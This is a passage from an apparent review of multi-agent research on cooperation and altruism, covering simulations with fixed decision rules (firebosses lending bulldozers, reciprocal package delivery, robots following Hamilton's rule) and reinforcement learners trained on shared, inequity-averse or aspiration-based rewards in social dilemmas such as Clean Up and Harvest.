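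## Simulations of agents with fixed decision rules

In practice, agents run short of resources, have to guess what other agents need and lose time asking for help they don't get. Researchers study these difficulties, most of which the proofs leave out, by programming each agent with a decision rule that stays fixed during a run, giving a group of agents a task and measuring how well they do. The results can show how the rules interact when resources are scarce or when agents follow different rules, but not whether agents would acquire these rules or keep them if they could switch.

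Many of the simulations include a "selfish" type, which asks for help but never gives any. This rule is narrower than self-interest, because a self-interested agent in repeated play might lend something today so that it can borrow tomorrow.

### Agents that lend bulldozers

Kalenka and Jennings tested a principle of "socially responsible" decision making in a warehouse simulation and found that it let both the individual agent and the whole system perform well. Hogg and Jennings objected that this work left out practical limits on resources. Glass and Grosz (2003), in *Socially Conscious Decision-Making*, added that its rules were specific to the warehouse and that the environment never varied.

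Hogg and Jennings made scarcity the main variable in their fire-fighting simulation. Each of the six firebosses controls one, two or three bulldozers, and no fire requires more than three. An agent's utility is higher when less land burns in its district, and the system's performance is higher when less burns in the whole park. Each run has two to six fires at random places and times, and Hogg and Jennings averaged their results over 12 runs.

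When a fire breaks out, a fireboss can fight it with what it has or ask a colleague for a bulldozer. Asking takes time, a borrowed bulldozer has to travel, and the colleague may refuse. The fireboss estimates how likely a refusal is and updates the estimate after each reply. It also estimates how much land the lender would lose if a fire started there in the meantime. Its attitude determines how it weighs that loss against its own gain:

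| Attitude | Weight on own land | Weight on others' land | Conduct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selfish | 1 | 0 | Asks, never lends |
| Selfish tendency | 0.75 | 0.25 | Asks if the benefit is noticeable |
| Balanced | 0.5 | 0.5 | Asks and lends if the benefit is clear |
| Social tendency | 0.25 | 0.75 | Asks and lends, giving others more weight |
| Selfless | 0 | 1 | Lends whenever it can, does not ask |

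In *Variable Sociability in Agent-Based Decision Making*, an earlier paper on the same simulation, Hogg and Jennings apply the second weight to the sum of the other agents' utilities. A balanced agent therefore counts every district equally, including its own, which makes it the same as an altruistic agent.

In the first experiments, all six agents had the same attitude. Balanced agents lost the least land across the park. Selfish agents did badly, especially with few bulldozers, because they wasted time on requests that other selfish agents were certain to refuse. Selfless agents did better than both self-biased types but worse than balanced ones. They did not ask for bulldozers, so one could stand idle near a fire even though its owner would have lent it. When each agent had three bulldozers, attitudes mattered less because most agents could manage alone.

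The results for individual agents are harder to interpret. Agents with a social tendency did very badly on this measure when bulldozers were scarce. Hogg and Jennings suggest that an extra bulldozer became so valuable that these agents asked for one despite their concern for others, while their neighbours stood to lose too much by lending. But an agent that gives others three times the weight it gives itself should ask less readily and lend more readily than a balanced agent. The same agents also did fairly well when Hogg and Jennings added up losses across the park. In a society of identical agents, the average loss per agent is a sixth of the park's total, so the two measures should agree. The individual figures come from one sample agent, whose location or luck may explain the discrepancy.

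### Selfish agents in a helpful society

Hogg and Jennings then took societies of six selfless or six balanced firebosses and replaced about 25, 50 or 75 per cent of them with selfish ones. In both societies, the remaining selfless or balanced agents lost more land as the number of selfish agents grew. Selfless agents were affected most because they granted every request they could, whereas balanced agents kept bulldozers they needed more than the borrower did.

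A few selfish agents improved the selfless society's performance across the whole park. They asked for idle bulldozers that nobody else would request, so more bulldozers reached fires. Once selfish agents became numerous, too few lenders were left and performance fell sharply. The balanced society got no such boost, since its members already asked for help, but its performance declined more steadily. A group therefore doesn't need selfish members to keep bulldozers circulating, because balanced agents do this equally well.

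Experiments by Amedeo Cesta and Maria Miceli also suggest that helpers should ask for help. In *Effects of different interaction attitudes on a multi-agent system performance* (1996), they classify agents as solitary, parasitic, selfish or social, based on how self-sufficient they are and whether they help others. Their social agents both seek and give help, and a society of them could tolerate exploiters without serious damage. In *Coexisting agents* (2001), they made giving help riskier and found the social attitude generally robust, though the damage an exploiter did depended on its strategy and on the environment. Hogg and Jennings note that exploiters also did more harm in Cesta and Miceli's system when resources were scarce.

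### Concern that depends on resources

An agent with a fixed attitude wastes effort in some situations. A fireboss facing a fast-moving fire can lose land while it calculates how a request would affect five colleagues. Hogg and Jennings therefore added a controller that monitors how many bulldozers the agent has, how dangerous its fire is, what the wind is doing and whom it has already asked. The controller then sets the weight on others' utilities, which colleagues to ask and whose welfare to count. The agent considers everyone when resources are plentiful, and fewer colleagues or only itself when they are scarce.

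Agents with this controller lost less land than selfish or balanced agents at every resource level, and the improvement for an individual agent was almost 50 per cent in some conditions. The whole park also lost less land. But the controller changes the weights, the choice of lenders and the amount of calculation at once, so the experiment cannot show how much of the gain came from adjusting concern for others and how much from acting sooner.

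Hogg and Jennings's controller partly resembles a satisficing rule. A satisficing fireboss could set its threshold at the number of bulldozers its own fire requires. With three bulldozers, it would lend one if its fire needed two, but refuse if its fire needed all three, however much land a colleague stood to lose. The controller sets no such minimum. It adjusts a weight, and an agent that puts any positive weight on others may still give up a bulldozer it needs if the borrower's gain is large enough. The agent also narrows its concern partly to save computing time, a reason unrelated to whether it has secured enough for itself.

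In a further version, each fireboss also learned which colleagues were worth asking for loans. It scored every colleague and updated the score after each request, based on how much land the loan would save. Losses fell again, but a single learning agent among selfish ones gained little because nobody would lend to it. Too much experimenting with new lenders also worsened results, because some of them were far from the fire. Although the agents learned whom to ask, the designers still set how much each one cared about others.

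### Helping those who help back

The agents in Sen's *Reciprocity*, unlike the firebosses, keep accounts of favours. Sen tested this rule in a 1996 simulation of package delivery. Agents collect packages from a central depot and deliver them along four roads, to addresses one to three units away. Delivering a package alone costs twice the distance to the address. An agent may ask another that is going along the same road to take its package too, but only if this saves the first agent more than it costs the helper.

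Suppose agent 1 is going to an address at distance 2, and agent 2 has a package for distance 3 on the same road. If agent 1 carries agent 2's package, its added cost is 1 for each of the first two units of distance and 2 for going one unit further and back, for a total of 4. Agent 2 saves 6.

Sen's "reciprocative" agent decides at random whether to help, with a probability that depends on the cost of helping and on past favours:

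probability = 1 / (1 + exp((*C* − *βA* − *B*)/*τ*))

Here *C* is the extra cost of helping, *A* is the agent's average cost per delivery, and *B* is the help it has received from the other agent minus the help it has given. Sen set *β* to 0.5 and *τ* to 0.75. If *A* is 4, an agent helps a stranger with probability 0.79 when *C* is 1, 0.5 when *C* is 2 and 0.06 when *C* is 4. If it has received 2 more from the other agent than it has given, the probability of helping when *C* is 2 rises to 0.94.

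The formula's element of chance gets cooperation started, because under strict reciprocity each agent would wait for the other to help first. The formula also takes account of how large a favour is. The better-known tit-for-tat rule ignores this and copies what the partner did last time. In Sen's example, a tit-for-tat agent would agree to a two-hour drive to the airport for someone who had spent 5 minutes collecting its photographs.

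Sen compared reciprocative agents with "individual" agents that neither ask for help nor give it, selfish agents, and "philanthropic" agents that always help. In this simulation, always helping is close to what an altruist would do, because an agent asks for help only if it would save more travel than it would add for the helper. Averaged over ten sets of deliveries, philanthropic agents travelled about a third less than individual ones when each had 500 packages to deliver. Groups of reciprocative agents did almost as well as philanthropic groups, and the gap narrowed as the number of agents rose from 25 to 100.

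Selfish agents could exploit reciprocative ones, but only for a while. After one unreturned favour that cost 2, a reciprocative agent grants another of the same size with probability 0.06, and after two with probability 0.005. But in a group of 100 with 25 selfish agents, each selfish agent can approach 75 reciprocative ones, which do not warn one another. Selfish agents therefore did better when there were few deliveries. When there were many, they ran out of willing helpers, while the reciprocative agents kept helping each other and did better. Sen suggests that agents could also lower another agent's balance each time it refuses a request, which would limit exploitation sooner.

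This gives an agent's owner a selfish reason to choose the helpful rule, at least in a long-lived group where most other agents reciprocate. Sen tested groups in which up to half the agents were selfish. The result also depends on agents recognising one another, agreeing on how much work a favour took, and having tasks for which help always produces a net saving.

Tit-for-tat agents had slightly lower average costs than reciprocative ones, by less than 5 per cent, because they kept helping partners who already owed them a lot. For the same reason, some of them did far more work than others. A designer who cares about how the work is distributed, as well as the total, may therefore prefer the reciprocative rule.

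### Agents that keep their commitments

Glass and Grosz gave agents a concern for their team's work rather than for particular colleagues. Twelve agents maintain a cluster of computers for 52 simulated weeks, with up to 400 tasks a week worth 5 to 100 units each. They also receive 250 to 350 outside offers a week, which pay more on average than the team's tasks but conflict with them. An agent that accepts an offer abandons its task, which another agent takes over if one is free. The whole team shares the cost of the disruption. Agents that often abandon tasks later receive less valuable ones.

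Glass and Grosz added to this a measure of conscience, called "brownie points". An agent that turns down an offer gains points equal to the value of the offer divided by the value of the task. An agent that abandons the task loses points equal to the square of the task's value divided by the value of the offer. If the task is worth 20 and the offer 40, the agent gains 2 points by staying and loses 10 by leaving.

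The agent compares the proportional effects on its expected income and its points, and gives the points a weight between 0 and 1. For example, if it has 100 points, accepting an offer and leaving might raise its expected income from 180 to 200. Staying would then give it 10 per cent less expected income than leaving, while leaving would give it about 12 per cent fewer points than staying. It therefore leaves if the weight on points is below about 0.46.

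Glass and Grosz averaged 30 runs for each setting. As they raised the weight, agents abandoned fewer tasks and the income from team tasks increased. But when the team was busiest, with ten tasks in every time slot, total income, which includes outside offers, was highest at a weight of about 0.3. The differences between this and nearby weights were within the margin of error. At higher weights, agents turned down offers that would have more than paid for the disruption.

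This is weak evidence against altruism, because brownie points do not measure welfare. An altruist would take an outside offer whenever the gain exceeded the loss from disruption, and would feel no other obligation to the task. Loyalty to assigned work limits total income here. Similarly, the selfless agents in Hogg and Jennings's park fell short because they ignored their own fires, where their resources would have been well used.

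The best weight also depended on the workload. When the team had less to do, total income changed little over a wide range of positive weights and was highest at 0. Glass and Grosz do not recommend 0, because at that weight agents abandoned many more tasks and the team's own work suffered. They could not explain why behaviour changed abruptly between weights of 0 and 0.1.

Agents that knew the team would break up after week 52 began to abandon more tasks about ten weeks before the end, and by the final week they abandoned nearly three times as many as agents with no known end date. In the proof about repeated games, a known last round rules out cooperation from the start. The simulated agents relied on a rough forecast of future income, so their cooperation weakened only near the end.

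All the agents in these runs had the same weight. Glass and Grosz also summarise a companion study of mixed teams, in which less responsible agents kept the full benefit of their outside offers while their colleagues bore part of the resulting loss. The less responsible agents earned only slightly more than the responsible ones, yet an all-responsible team did better than an all-irresponsible one. Owners choosing which agent to send would therefore face a dilemma like that of the principals in the giving game. Sen's reciprocative agents reduce the temptation to send an irresponsible agent by refusing further help to those who do not return it, whereas responsible agents in Glass and Grosz's teams continue to bear their share of the loss, whoever causes the disruption.

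### Robots that follow Hamilton's rule

Recent work gives robots a hand-written altruistic decision rule based on Hamilton's rule, which compares the cost of helping with the benefit to the recipient, weighted by relatedness. Robots have no genes, so *Hamilton's Rule for Enabling Altruism in Multi-Agent Systems* defines the relatedness of robot 1 to robot 2 as the importance of robot 2's task divided by the importance of robot 1's task. Unlike genetic relatedness, this ratio can be greater than 1.

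In the paper's example, two robots must swap places, and a repulsive force pushes them apart when they come close. Suppose each robot's top speed is 1 and the force pushes it back at a speed of 1/*d* when the robots are *d* apart. If they meet head on, they slow down and stop at a distance of 1, each still trying to go forward. Every other direction points less directly at its goal, so a robot that only maximises its immediate progress stays where it is.

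Hamilton's rule restricts what each robot may do. Suppose pressing ahead would save robot 1 two seconds and delay robot 2 by three. If their tasks are equally important, the delay outweighs the time saved, so robot 1 must choose another movement. The same applies to robot 2, so they go around each other. If robot 1's task is twice as important, robot 1 counts robot 2's three-second delay as only 1.5 seconds and may press ahead. Robot 2 counts the same delay to robot 1 as 6 seconds and must give way. In the simulation, the robot with the less important task backed up and then took the longer detour.

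Multiplying both sides of the rule by the importance of the helper's own task gives a comparison of weighted payoffs. When all tasks are equally important, a robot that follows the rule accepts a cost only if the sum of payoffs does not fall, as an altruist would. "Relatedness" here is a priority that the designer assigns, and it would not make robots with different owners give weight to each other's payoffs.

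A second simulation has eight robots and measures costs and benefits in the same unit. One robot has an importance of a million, another of a thousand and the other six of 1. The six moved out of the way of the most important robot, some of them away from their own goals. A theorem in the paper guarantees that others' progress offsets these setbacks when both are weighted by the robots' importance. Under the rule, robots consider only immediate effects, so they do not plan detours. The simulations illustrate the rule with a few selected paths and do not measure how often it would fail.

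*Cooperative Risk-Aware Exploration in Heterogeneous Multi-Robot Systems Using Algorithmic Altruism* (Butler, Certório and colleagues, 2026) compares altruistic and selfish decision rules in robots that plan ahead. Four robots explore an area with two known hazards. Each repeatedly plans a short route that should yield new information, avoid places that other robots cover and limit its own risk. A selfish robot maximises only its own score on these criteria. An altruistic robot adds the other robots' scores, each multiplied by that robot's value relative to its own. For example, a robot with a value of 15 would give the score of a robot with a value of 40 about 2.7 times the weight of its own.

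Butler and colleagues ran 50 trials for five combinations of values and attitudes to risk. Altruistic teams gathered about as much information about the area as selfish ones, and their robots consistently kept further apart, which reduced duplicated work. When the robots were highly valued or differed in value, altruism also lowered the total risk weighted by value, because the less valuable robots went nearer to the hazards. Altruism mainly changed which robots took the risks, rather than simply making the team more cautious.

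The altruistic rule protects valuable robots somewhat more strongly than the numbers suggest. A robot's value already multiplies the risk term in its own score, and the rule multiplies the whole score by value again. A given risk to a robot worth 40 therefore counts about seven times as much as the same risk to one worth 15. The trials are also less varied than their number suggests, because the hazards and starting positions stayed the same and only the robots' initial plans varied at random. Butler and colleagues also ran the altruistic planner on physical robots and showed that it works in real time, but they did not compare it with the selfish one in those runs.

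The robots provably reach the best weighted total if that total has a single peak of a suitable shape. Otherwise, they may stop at a plan that none of them can improve alone, although several could improve it together. Altruists in congestion games can get stuck in the same way.

In *Learning Altruistic Collaboration in Heterogeneous Multi-Team Systems*, Karam, Lin and colleagues (2026) also apply the rule to transfers of whole robots between teams that fight fires in different places. Earlier work proves that the rule leads to the best possible allocation if all robots are identical, each additional robot helps a team no more than the last, and each team sends and receives at most one robot at a time.

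The guarantee does not extend to robots with different abilities, because the rule is applied to each transfer separately. Suppose a team needs both a sensor robot and a water-carrying robot to put out its fire, and has neither. Putting out the fire is worth 10, and each robot is worth 1 to its present team. Sending only one robot brings no benefit, so neither transfer passes the test, although sending both would gain 8. Simultaneous transfers can also pass the test separately but cause a loss together. Suppose two teams each have a sensor robot worth 3 to them, and a third team would gain 5 from one sensor robot but nothing more from a second. Each transfer passes on its own, but making both loses 1 overall.

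Finding the best allocation of different types of robots is computationally hard, so Karam and colleagues trained a neural network to imitate the best single round of transfers in small examples. In five paired trials with 15 physical robots, teams that used the network controlled the fire in all five, while teams that never exchanged robots controlled it in two. The results support moving robots between teams, but the trials did not compare Hamilton's rule with another way of choosing which robots to move.

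## Learning agents rewarded for what others receive

In reinforcement learning, an agent tries actions, gets a numerical reward after each one, and gradually shifts towards the actions that bring the highest total reward. The designer chooses the reward, and the agent learns the decision rule.

A designer can train an agent only on its own payoff, the reward it earns in a game, or on a utility that also counts what others earn. Researchers usually compare the two in sequential social dilemmas, games of many steps in which cooperation takes sustained effort or restraint. In Clean Up, an agent earns 1 for each apple it eats, but apples stop growing when waste fills a nearby river, and cleaning the river earns nothing. In Harvest (also called Commons Harvest), apples grow back faster when more of them remain nearby, and a patch never recovers once agents have eaten its last apple.

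### Why learning from one's own reward leads to defection

In the game Clean Up, an agent that cleans the river gives up time it could spend eating, and others may eat the apples that grow as a result. Its own reward barely reflects the benefit, so training discourages cleaning. Guo, Shi and colleagues (2025) trained agents on their own rewards alone in *SocialJax*, a suite of nine such games, and the agents earned nothing in Clean Up.

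In Harvest, an agent that takes the last apple in a patch gets the whole apple but bears only part of the later loss. In *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas*, Willis, Du and colleagues (2025) trained self-interested agents in groups of increasing size. Groups of two to four harvested sustainably in all five training runs. In groups of five to seven, each agent's share of the loss was small enough to give it an incentive to overharvest, and the groups quickly ate all the apples.

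Proofs about repeated play show that self-interested agents can sustain cooperation by threatening to retaliate, but not that a learner will find such a strategy. Willis and colleagues point out that these learners treat one another as fixed parts of the environment and so do not anticipate how others will respond to what they do.

### Sharing rewards

The most direct remedy is to let each agent learn from a mixture of its own and others' rewards. If *rᵢ* is agent *i*'s own reward and *s* is the share it keeps, its utility in a group of *n* is

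*Uᵢ* = *s* *rᵢ* + (1 − *s*) × (average reward of the other *n* − 1 agents)

The agent is self-interested at *s* = 1 and altruistic at *s* = 1/*n*, where every agent's reward counts equally. Mohamed, Kotamreddy and Jose (2026), in *Self-Referenced Social Preferences*, trace this kind of prosocial reward to Alexander Peysakhovich and Adam Lerer, who found in 2018 that prosocial learners solved generalised Stag Hunts better than selfish ones.

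Willis and colleagues look for the largest share *s* of their own rewards that agents can keep and still cooperate fully. In a public goods game with four agents and a multiplier of 2, each contributed unit gives every agent 0.5. After rewards are shared, an agent that contributes a unit loses *s* and gains 0.5, so it contributes if *s* is below ½. At *s* = ½, agents weigh their own payoffs against others' in the same ratio as at the game's selfishness level, which is also ½.

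In longer games, finding the share requires training. The training starts with agents that have already learned to act selfishly, which makes the test demanding, and then increases the sharing in steps. In one game with seven agents, the group earned 208 on average when each agent kept 46 per cent of its reward, 295 at 33 per cent and 540 at 29 per cent. Sharing more brought no further gain. At 29 per cent, an agent gives another's reward about 0.4 times the weight of its own, so the best result did not require full altruism.

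It can even be harmful. With a fully common reward, an agent that does something useful sees the same number as an agent that does nothing, and that number also moves with everything the others do. The agent therefore struggles to learn which of its own actions helped, a difficulty known as credit assignment. It may also become a "lazy agent" that lives off the others' work. Guo and colleagues tested this by varying how much weight an agent gives each other agent's reward relative to its own:

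| Game | 0 (self-interested) | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 (common reward) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean Up | 0 | 1,260 | 1,780 | 1,310 | 970 |
| Harvest, open field | 67 | 70 | 283 | 393 | 420 |
| Coop Mining | 446 | 727 | 741 | 729 | 726 |
| Gift Refinement | 105 | 184 | 299 | 342 | 505 |

In Coop Mining, agents can mine iron alone or more valuable gold together, and a small weight on others' rewards is enough for a high return. In Gift Refinement, tokens become more valuable when agents give them away, and the return is much lower under anything short of a common reward. In Clean Up, the return peaks at an intermediate weight. Guo and colleagues hypothesize that this is due to credit assignment, because an agent that keeps some individual reward gets a clearer signal about its own actions. Agents cleaned about as many river tiles under a common reward as at the peak, so more cleaning does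 not explain the higher return. Results at the peak varied widely between runs, with a standard deviation of 340.

### Setting the share from the selfishness level

The selfishness level might tell a designer how much sharing to use. It is the smallest weight on total welfare at which the best outcome becomes an equilibrium. Roesch and colleagues extend it to sequential dilemmas with two players. They treat each state in which the players face a dilemma as a separate small game, calculate its level, and use the highest as the level of the whole game. If mutual cooperation gives each player 2 and a lone defector gets 3, the level is 1. If a lone defector gets 3.5 in another state, the level there is 3, so the level of the whole game is also 3. One opportunity for exploitation can therefore determine the weight for the whole game, even if it rarely arises.

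They then trained agents in Clean Up and Harvest, giving each agent its own reward plus α times the group's total, and averaged the results over five runs. Both games were too complex for them to calculate the level, so they chose α by hand. Setting α to 100 noticeably improved welfare in both games.

At α = 100, an agent gives its own reward a weight of 101 and each other agent's reward a weight of 100. The experiment therefore supports giving agents a nearly common reward, but it does not test whether the calculated selfishness level would have been a good choice. A fuller version of the study, *Selfishness Level Induces Cooperation in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, describes the experiments as exploratory.

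A weight of 100 also makes the rewards much larger, which can affect learning by itself. Mohamed and colleagues check for this in their own experiments with a control that rescales an agent's own reward and leaves out everyone else's. In Harvest, this control reached higher Nash welfare than any of the learners rewarded for what others receive.

### Penalising inequality

A designer can also make agents dislike gaps between their rewards. Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018), in *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*, brought this idea from behavioural economics to learning agents. Each agent has a running total *eᵢ*, in which older rewards gradually fade, and its utility is

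*Uᵢ* = *rᵢ* − *A*/(*n* − 1) × Σⱼ max(*eᵢ* − *eⱼ*, 0) − *B*/(*n* − 1) × Σⱼ max(*eⱼ* − *eᵢ*, 0)

Here *A* is the agent's aversion to being ahead, *B* is its aversion to being behind, and both sums run over the other agents.

Suppose four agents in Clean Up have running totals of 8 from eating apples, while a fifth has 0 because it has been cleaning. Each eater is 8 ahead of one agent and loses 2*A*. The cleaner is 8 behind four agents and loses 8*B*. Aversion to being ahead therefore gives the eaters a reason to help clean, while aversion to being behind penalises the only agent that is cleaning. In the 2018 experiment, aversion to being ahead promoted cooperation in Clean Up, but aversion to being behind did not.

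The running total counts only past rewards, so an agent that has just eaten seems far ahead of one that has just cleaned, even if apples are about to grow beside the cleaner. When Mohamed and colleagues strongly penalized agents for being ahead, the agents stopped eating altogether. In their version of Harvest, an agent can also fire a beam that reduces its own reward by 1 and its target's by 50. Agents averse to inequality either almost stopped harvesting or shot at one another, and the group's average total was −1,935.

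Adding an estimate of the reward each agent would receive next solved the problem in Clean Up. Each of the five agents then ate about a fifth of the apples and did about a fifth of the cleaning. *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation* (2026) also uses expected future rewards, to which it applies a utility that combines altruism and fairness. But when Mohamed and colleagues limited each agent's view to a 15-by-15-square window, the estimates made from this partial view showed gaps that did not exist, and cooperation collapsed.

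In Clean Up, agents with a prosocial reward produced about 1,530 apples, compared with roughly 1,350 for agents that shared the work equally. However, two of the five prosocial agents did 96 per cent of the cleaning, and the poorest earned nothing. The prosocial group therefore does better if welfare is measured by the sum of the agents' earnings, but worse if it is measured by the minimum or the product.

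### Targeting a ratio of rewards

Kevin McKee and colleagues introduced social value orientation to learning agents in 2020, drawing on a theory from social psychology about how people weigh their own outcomes against others'. An agent's reward angle is

θ = arctan(average reward of the others / own reward)

The designer picks a target angle, and the agent's utility is its own reward minus *w* times the distance between the actual and target angles. The actual angle is 45° when everyone earns the same. A target of 0° favours outcomes where only the agent earns, and 90° favours outcomes where only the others do.

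Guo and colleagues tried five target angles. Total rewards in Clean Up were close to 0 at 0° and 22.5°, 51 at 45°, 1,060 at 67.5° and 1,411 at 90°. The poor result at 45° makes sense, because a group in which everyone earns 1 meets that target just as well as a group in which everyone earns 10. The comparison somewhat favours 90°, since they tuned *w* at that angle and used the same value for the others.

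An extreme target can also reduce what agents earn. In the open version of Harvest, agents with a target of 90° earned 255, compared with 420 under a common reward. Some of the 90° agents left apples uneaten for others. An altruistic agent would eat an apple that nobody else was going to use, because it also values its own reward.

Mohamed and colleagues use the same name for a different formula. It adds to the agent's reward cos φ times the agent's own running total and sin φ times the others' average. This works like a weighted sum, so the agent gains when everyone's reward rises, even if the ratio stays the same.

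### Unequal agents and hidden rewards

A gap in rewards is a poor sign of selfishness if agents differ in what they can earn. In *Fairness over Equality*, Demir, Aydın and colleagues (2026) had ten agents play Harvest, five with a reward of 0.5 per apple and five with 1.5. With inequity aversion, the low-reward agents fell so far behind that they stopped moving. With a target angle of 45°, the low-reward agents used their beams to remove the high-reward agents from the game temporarily, because this narrowed the gap.

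Demir and colleagues correct for this by placing each agent's running total on a scale from its own lowest value so far to its highest. An agent at 4 on a scale from 0 to 5 and another at 12 on a scale from 0 to 15 both score 0.8, so neither counts as ahead. They also let designers give influential agents stronger social motives, and have agents pass on what they know about others they cannot see. With these changes, low-reward agents no longer singled out the high-reward ones, and Harvest became more sustainable. But the scale depends on each agent's own experience, so an agent that has never done well can score 1 at a very low total.

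All these formulas require information about others' rewards, which agents with different owners may not share. Mohamed and colleagues instead have each agent learn to predict its own rewards and apply the same model to what it sees others do. They tested this in Escape Room, where several agents must each lose 1 unit of reward to pull a lever so that others can leave and earn 10. An agent that has left before has learned the reward for leaving, so it can predict the benefit to another agent at the door.

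In Escape Room and Clean Up, the best of these agents did as well as agents that saw the true rewards, but in Harvest they did worse. The method assumes that all agents value the same events equally. When two of the five agents in Clean Up valued apples at 2 instead of 1, the group's total reward was still similar to that of agents that saw the true rewards. Neither kind of agent left more apples to those that valued them most, which altruistic agents should do.

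### Meeting self-interested agents

Altruistic learners usually train with others like themselves, and may never learn to protect themselves from defectors. Guo and colleagues mixed agents trained on a common reward with agents trained on their own rewards, and ran each game 30 times. In the open version of Harvest, a single self-interested agent severely reduced the others' rewards by stripping the apple patches that the altruistic agents were leaving to regrow. When walls divided the apples between two rooms, only multiple self-interested agents did this much damage, because a lone agent that had emptied one room had to find its way into the other.

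In Clean Up, at least three cooperators had to clean before apples would grow. Once enough agents were cleaning, a self-interested agent could earn more by eating apples instead. Coop Mining and a game based on the Prisoner's Dilemma gave agents a similar incentive not to cooperate. In the other six games, an agent did better by cooperating if everyone else cooperated. These included Coins, in which taking a coin of the other agent's colour harms that agent.

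*Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (2025) describes an agent as robust against exploitation if it stops cooperating when it has evidence that the other agent is uncooperative. An agent rewarded with a fixed share of others' rewards values a defector's gains as much as a cooperator's, so the shared reward does not by itself make its cooperation depend on whether the other agent cooperates.

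Reward exchange gives an altruistic agent some protection if agents actually transfer their rewards under a contract, as Willis and colleagues envisage. Suppose two agents in the all-or-nothing giving game each keep 60 per cent of what they earn and pass on the rest. If only one gives, their earnings of 0 and 30 become 12 and 18 after the transfer. The agent that did not give would have done better by giving, since both would then have had 20. If the altruistic agent merely counts the other's reward in its own utility, no transfer takes place and it is left with 0.

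### Helping by keeping options open

A helper may not know what another agent wants, let alone how much reward it receives. Franzmeyer, Malinowski and Henriques (2021), in *Learning Altruistic Behaviours in Reinforcement Learning without External Rewards*, train a helper to give another agent, the leader, as much choice as possible. They reason that agents with very different goals tend to benefit from being able to reach many future states. The helper's main reward is the leader's choice, which they measure in three ways:

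- discrete choice, the number of states the leader can reach within a given number of steps
- entropic choice, which also takes account of how evenly the probabilities are spread over those states
- immediate choice, which measures how evenly they are spread over the leader's next actions.

If the leader can reach four states with equal probability, its discrete choice is 4 and its entropic choice is 2 bits. If it instead reaches one of them with probability 0.97, for example, its discrete choice is still 4 but its entropic choice falls to about 0.24 bits. The helper gives its own payoff essentially no weight, so it is a selfless agent in the terms used here.

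In one test, a leader could reach an apple only if the helper stood on a switch that held a door open. The helper learned to do this when it looked far enough ahead and gave enough weight to the future. With a short look-ahead and little weight on the future, it left the door shut. In another test, the apple lay in a dead end. A helper with a short look-ahead that gave a lot of weight to the future blocked the entrance even though the leader wanted to go in, because a dead end offers few choices. Helpers rewarded directly for the leader's success avoided both mistakes.

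In a larger game, two agents had to stand on different sides of an apple to collect it. Helpers trained on the leader's immediate choice did about as well as helpers that received the leader's reward. In a game of tag, the helpers trained on immediate choice protected the leader better than those that received its reward, possibly because the leader's choice changes at every step and so provides a more frequent signal than being caught.

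Franzmeyer and colleagues calculated immediate choice in these two games directly from the leader's decision rule. In practice, a helper would have to estimate that rule. The measure could also reward a helper for keeping the leader undecided, because a leader with a definite destination has little immediate choice.

### Inferring altruism from behaviour

A helper could instead try to infer others' goals from what they do, which is easier if it sees them in several groups. If one chef keeps blocking a colleague's way to the cooking pot, the chef may want the pot or may want the colleague to fail. With a different colleague, a spiteful chef would obstruct something else.

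Villin and Dimitrakakis prove that an observer who knows neither the agents' private rewards nor their altruism levels can infer both from the agents' behavior. If every agent appears in two groups whose other members behave differently enough, the observer can determine its altruism level exactly and its private reward up to a constant. The proof assumes a particular kind of equilibrium, in which agents choose better actions more often but sometimes make mistakes.

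Their practical method relaxes this assumption. It first estimates which decision rules could have produced the observed behaviour, then looks for private rewards and altruism levels under which those rules would be nearly the best available. The model still assumes that agents know one another's private rewards, care equally about everyone they meet, and get private rewards that depend only on the situation and their own actions. The agents' decisions depend only on the current state, so the model cannot represent an agent that returns past favours.

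Villin and Dimitrakakis tested the method on randomly generated games with 512 states, in which three of four agents played at a time. On a scale where random guessing has an error of 1, the method's error in estimating altruism was 0.024 with data from several groups and 0.352 with the same amount of data from one group. Two earlier methods, which used one group, had errors of 0.855 and 3.313. The simulated agents followed the assumed form of altruism exactly, so these results do not show how well the method would work on people or on agents with other motives.

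Villin and Dimitrakakis also simulated a kitchen in which three slightly antisocial chefs worked in pairs. The method estimated altruism with an error of 0.008 using data from all three pairs, compared with 0.076 using data from one pair. They then used the inferred private rewards to build an AI partner whose altruism they could set at any level. Raising the partner's altruism helped the chef working with it almost as much as when the partner knew the true rewards. When they inferred the rewards with one of the earlier methods, raising the partner's intended altruism did not help the chef and sometimes made the chef worse off, because the partner was promoting goals the chef did not have.

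## Learning agents with a target level of their own reward

A learning agent can aim for a target level of reward instead of as much as possible. Some of these agents adjust their target based on the rewards they recently received. Others have a fixed target, such as an energy level to maintain. Neither kind considers other agents' rewards unless a designer includes them.

### Aspiration learning

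In aspiration learning, an agent keeps its action as long as the reward is at least its aspiration level. If the reward is lower, the agent may switch to another action. The aspiration level moves up or down towards recent rewards.

Karandikar and colleagues (1998) analysed two agents of this kind in repeated games with two actions each, including the Prisoner's Dilemma. An agent whose payoff falls below its target, or aspiration, switches actions with a probability that depends on the size of the shortfall. Aspirations also occasionally shift at random. If aspirations change slowly enough and random shifts are rare, both agents eventually cooperate most of the time.

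Stimpson and Goodrich, in *Learning To Cooperate in a Social Dilemma* (2003), extended the rule to more agents and more actions. In each round, an agent

1. repeats its last action if the reward was at least its aspiration level, and otherwise picks any of its actions at random
2. sets its new aspiration level to *h* times the old one plus (1 − *h*) times the latest reward.

The number *h* lies between 0 and 1, and aspirations change slowly when *h* is close to 1. An agent can follow this rule without knowing the game's payoffs or what the other agents did.

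Stimpson and Goodrich tested the rule in a game where each of *N* agents has *M* units, which it can keep or contribute to a group goal. If the average contribution is *ū*, an agent that contributes *uᵢ* gets

(*ū* − *k* *uᵢ*) / (*M*(1 − *k*))

Here *k* is the value of a kept unit and lies between 1/*N* and 1. In this range, an agent always gains by keeping a unit, but all agents do best if they all contribute everything.

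### Why two aspiration learners end up cooperating

With two agents, one unit each and *k* = 0.6, the payoffs form a Prisoner's Dilemma:

| | Agent 2 contributes | Agent 2 keeps |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1 contributes** | 1, 1 | −0.25, 1.25 |
| **Agent 1 keeps** | 1.25, −0.25 | 0, 0 |

Suppose both aspirations start at 1.5 and *h* is 0.99. No payoff is high enough at first, so both agents choose at random and earn 0.5 on average, which pulls their aspirations down. The outcomes that satisfy them change on the way:

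| Both aspirations | Who is satisfied |
|---|---|
| Above 1.25 | Nobody |
| Above 1, up to 1.25 | Only an agent that keeps its unit while the other contributes |
| Above 0, up to 1 | Both agents if both contribute, or a lone keeper |
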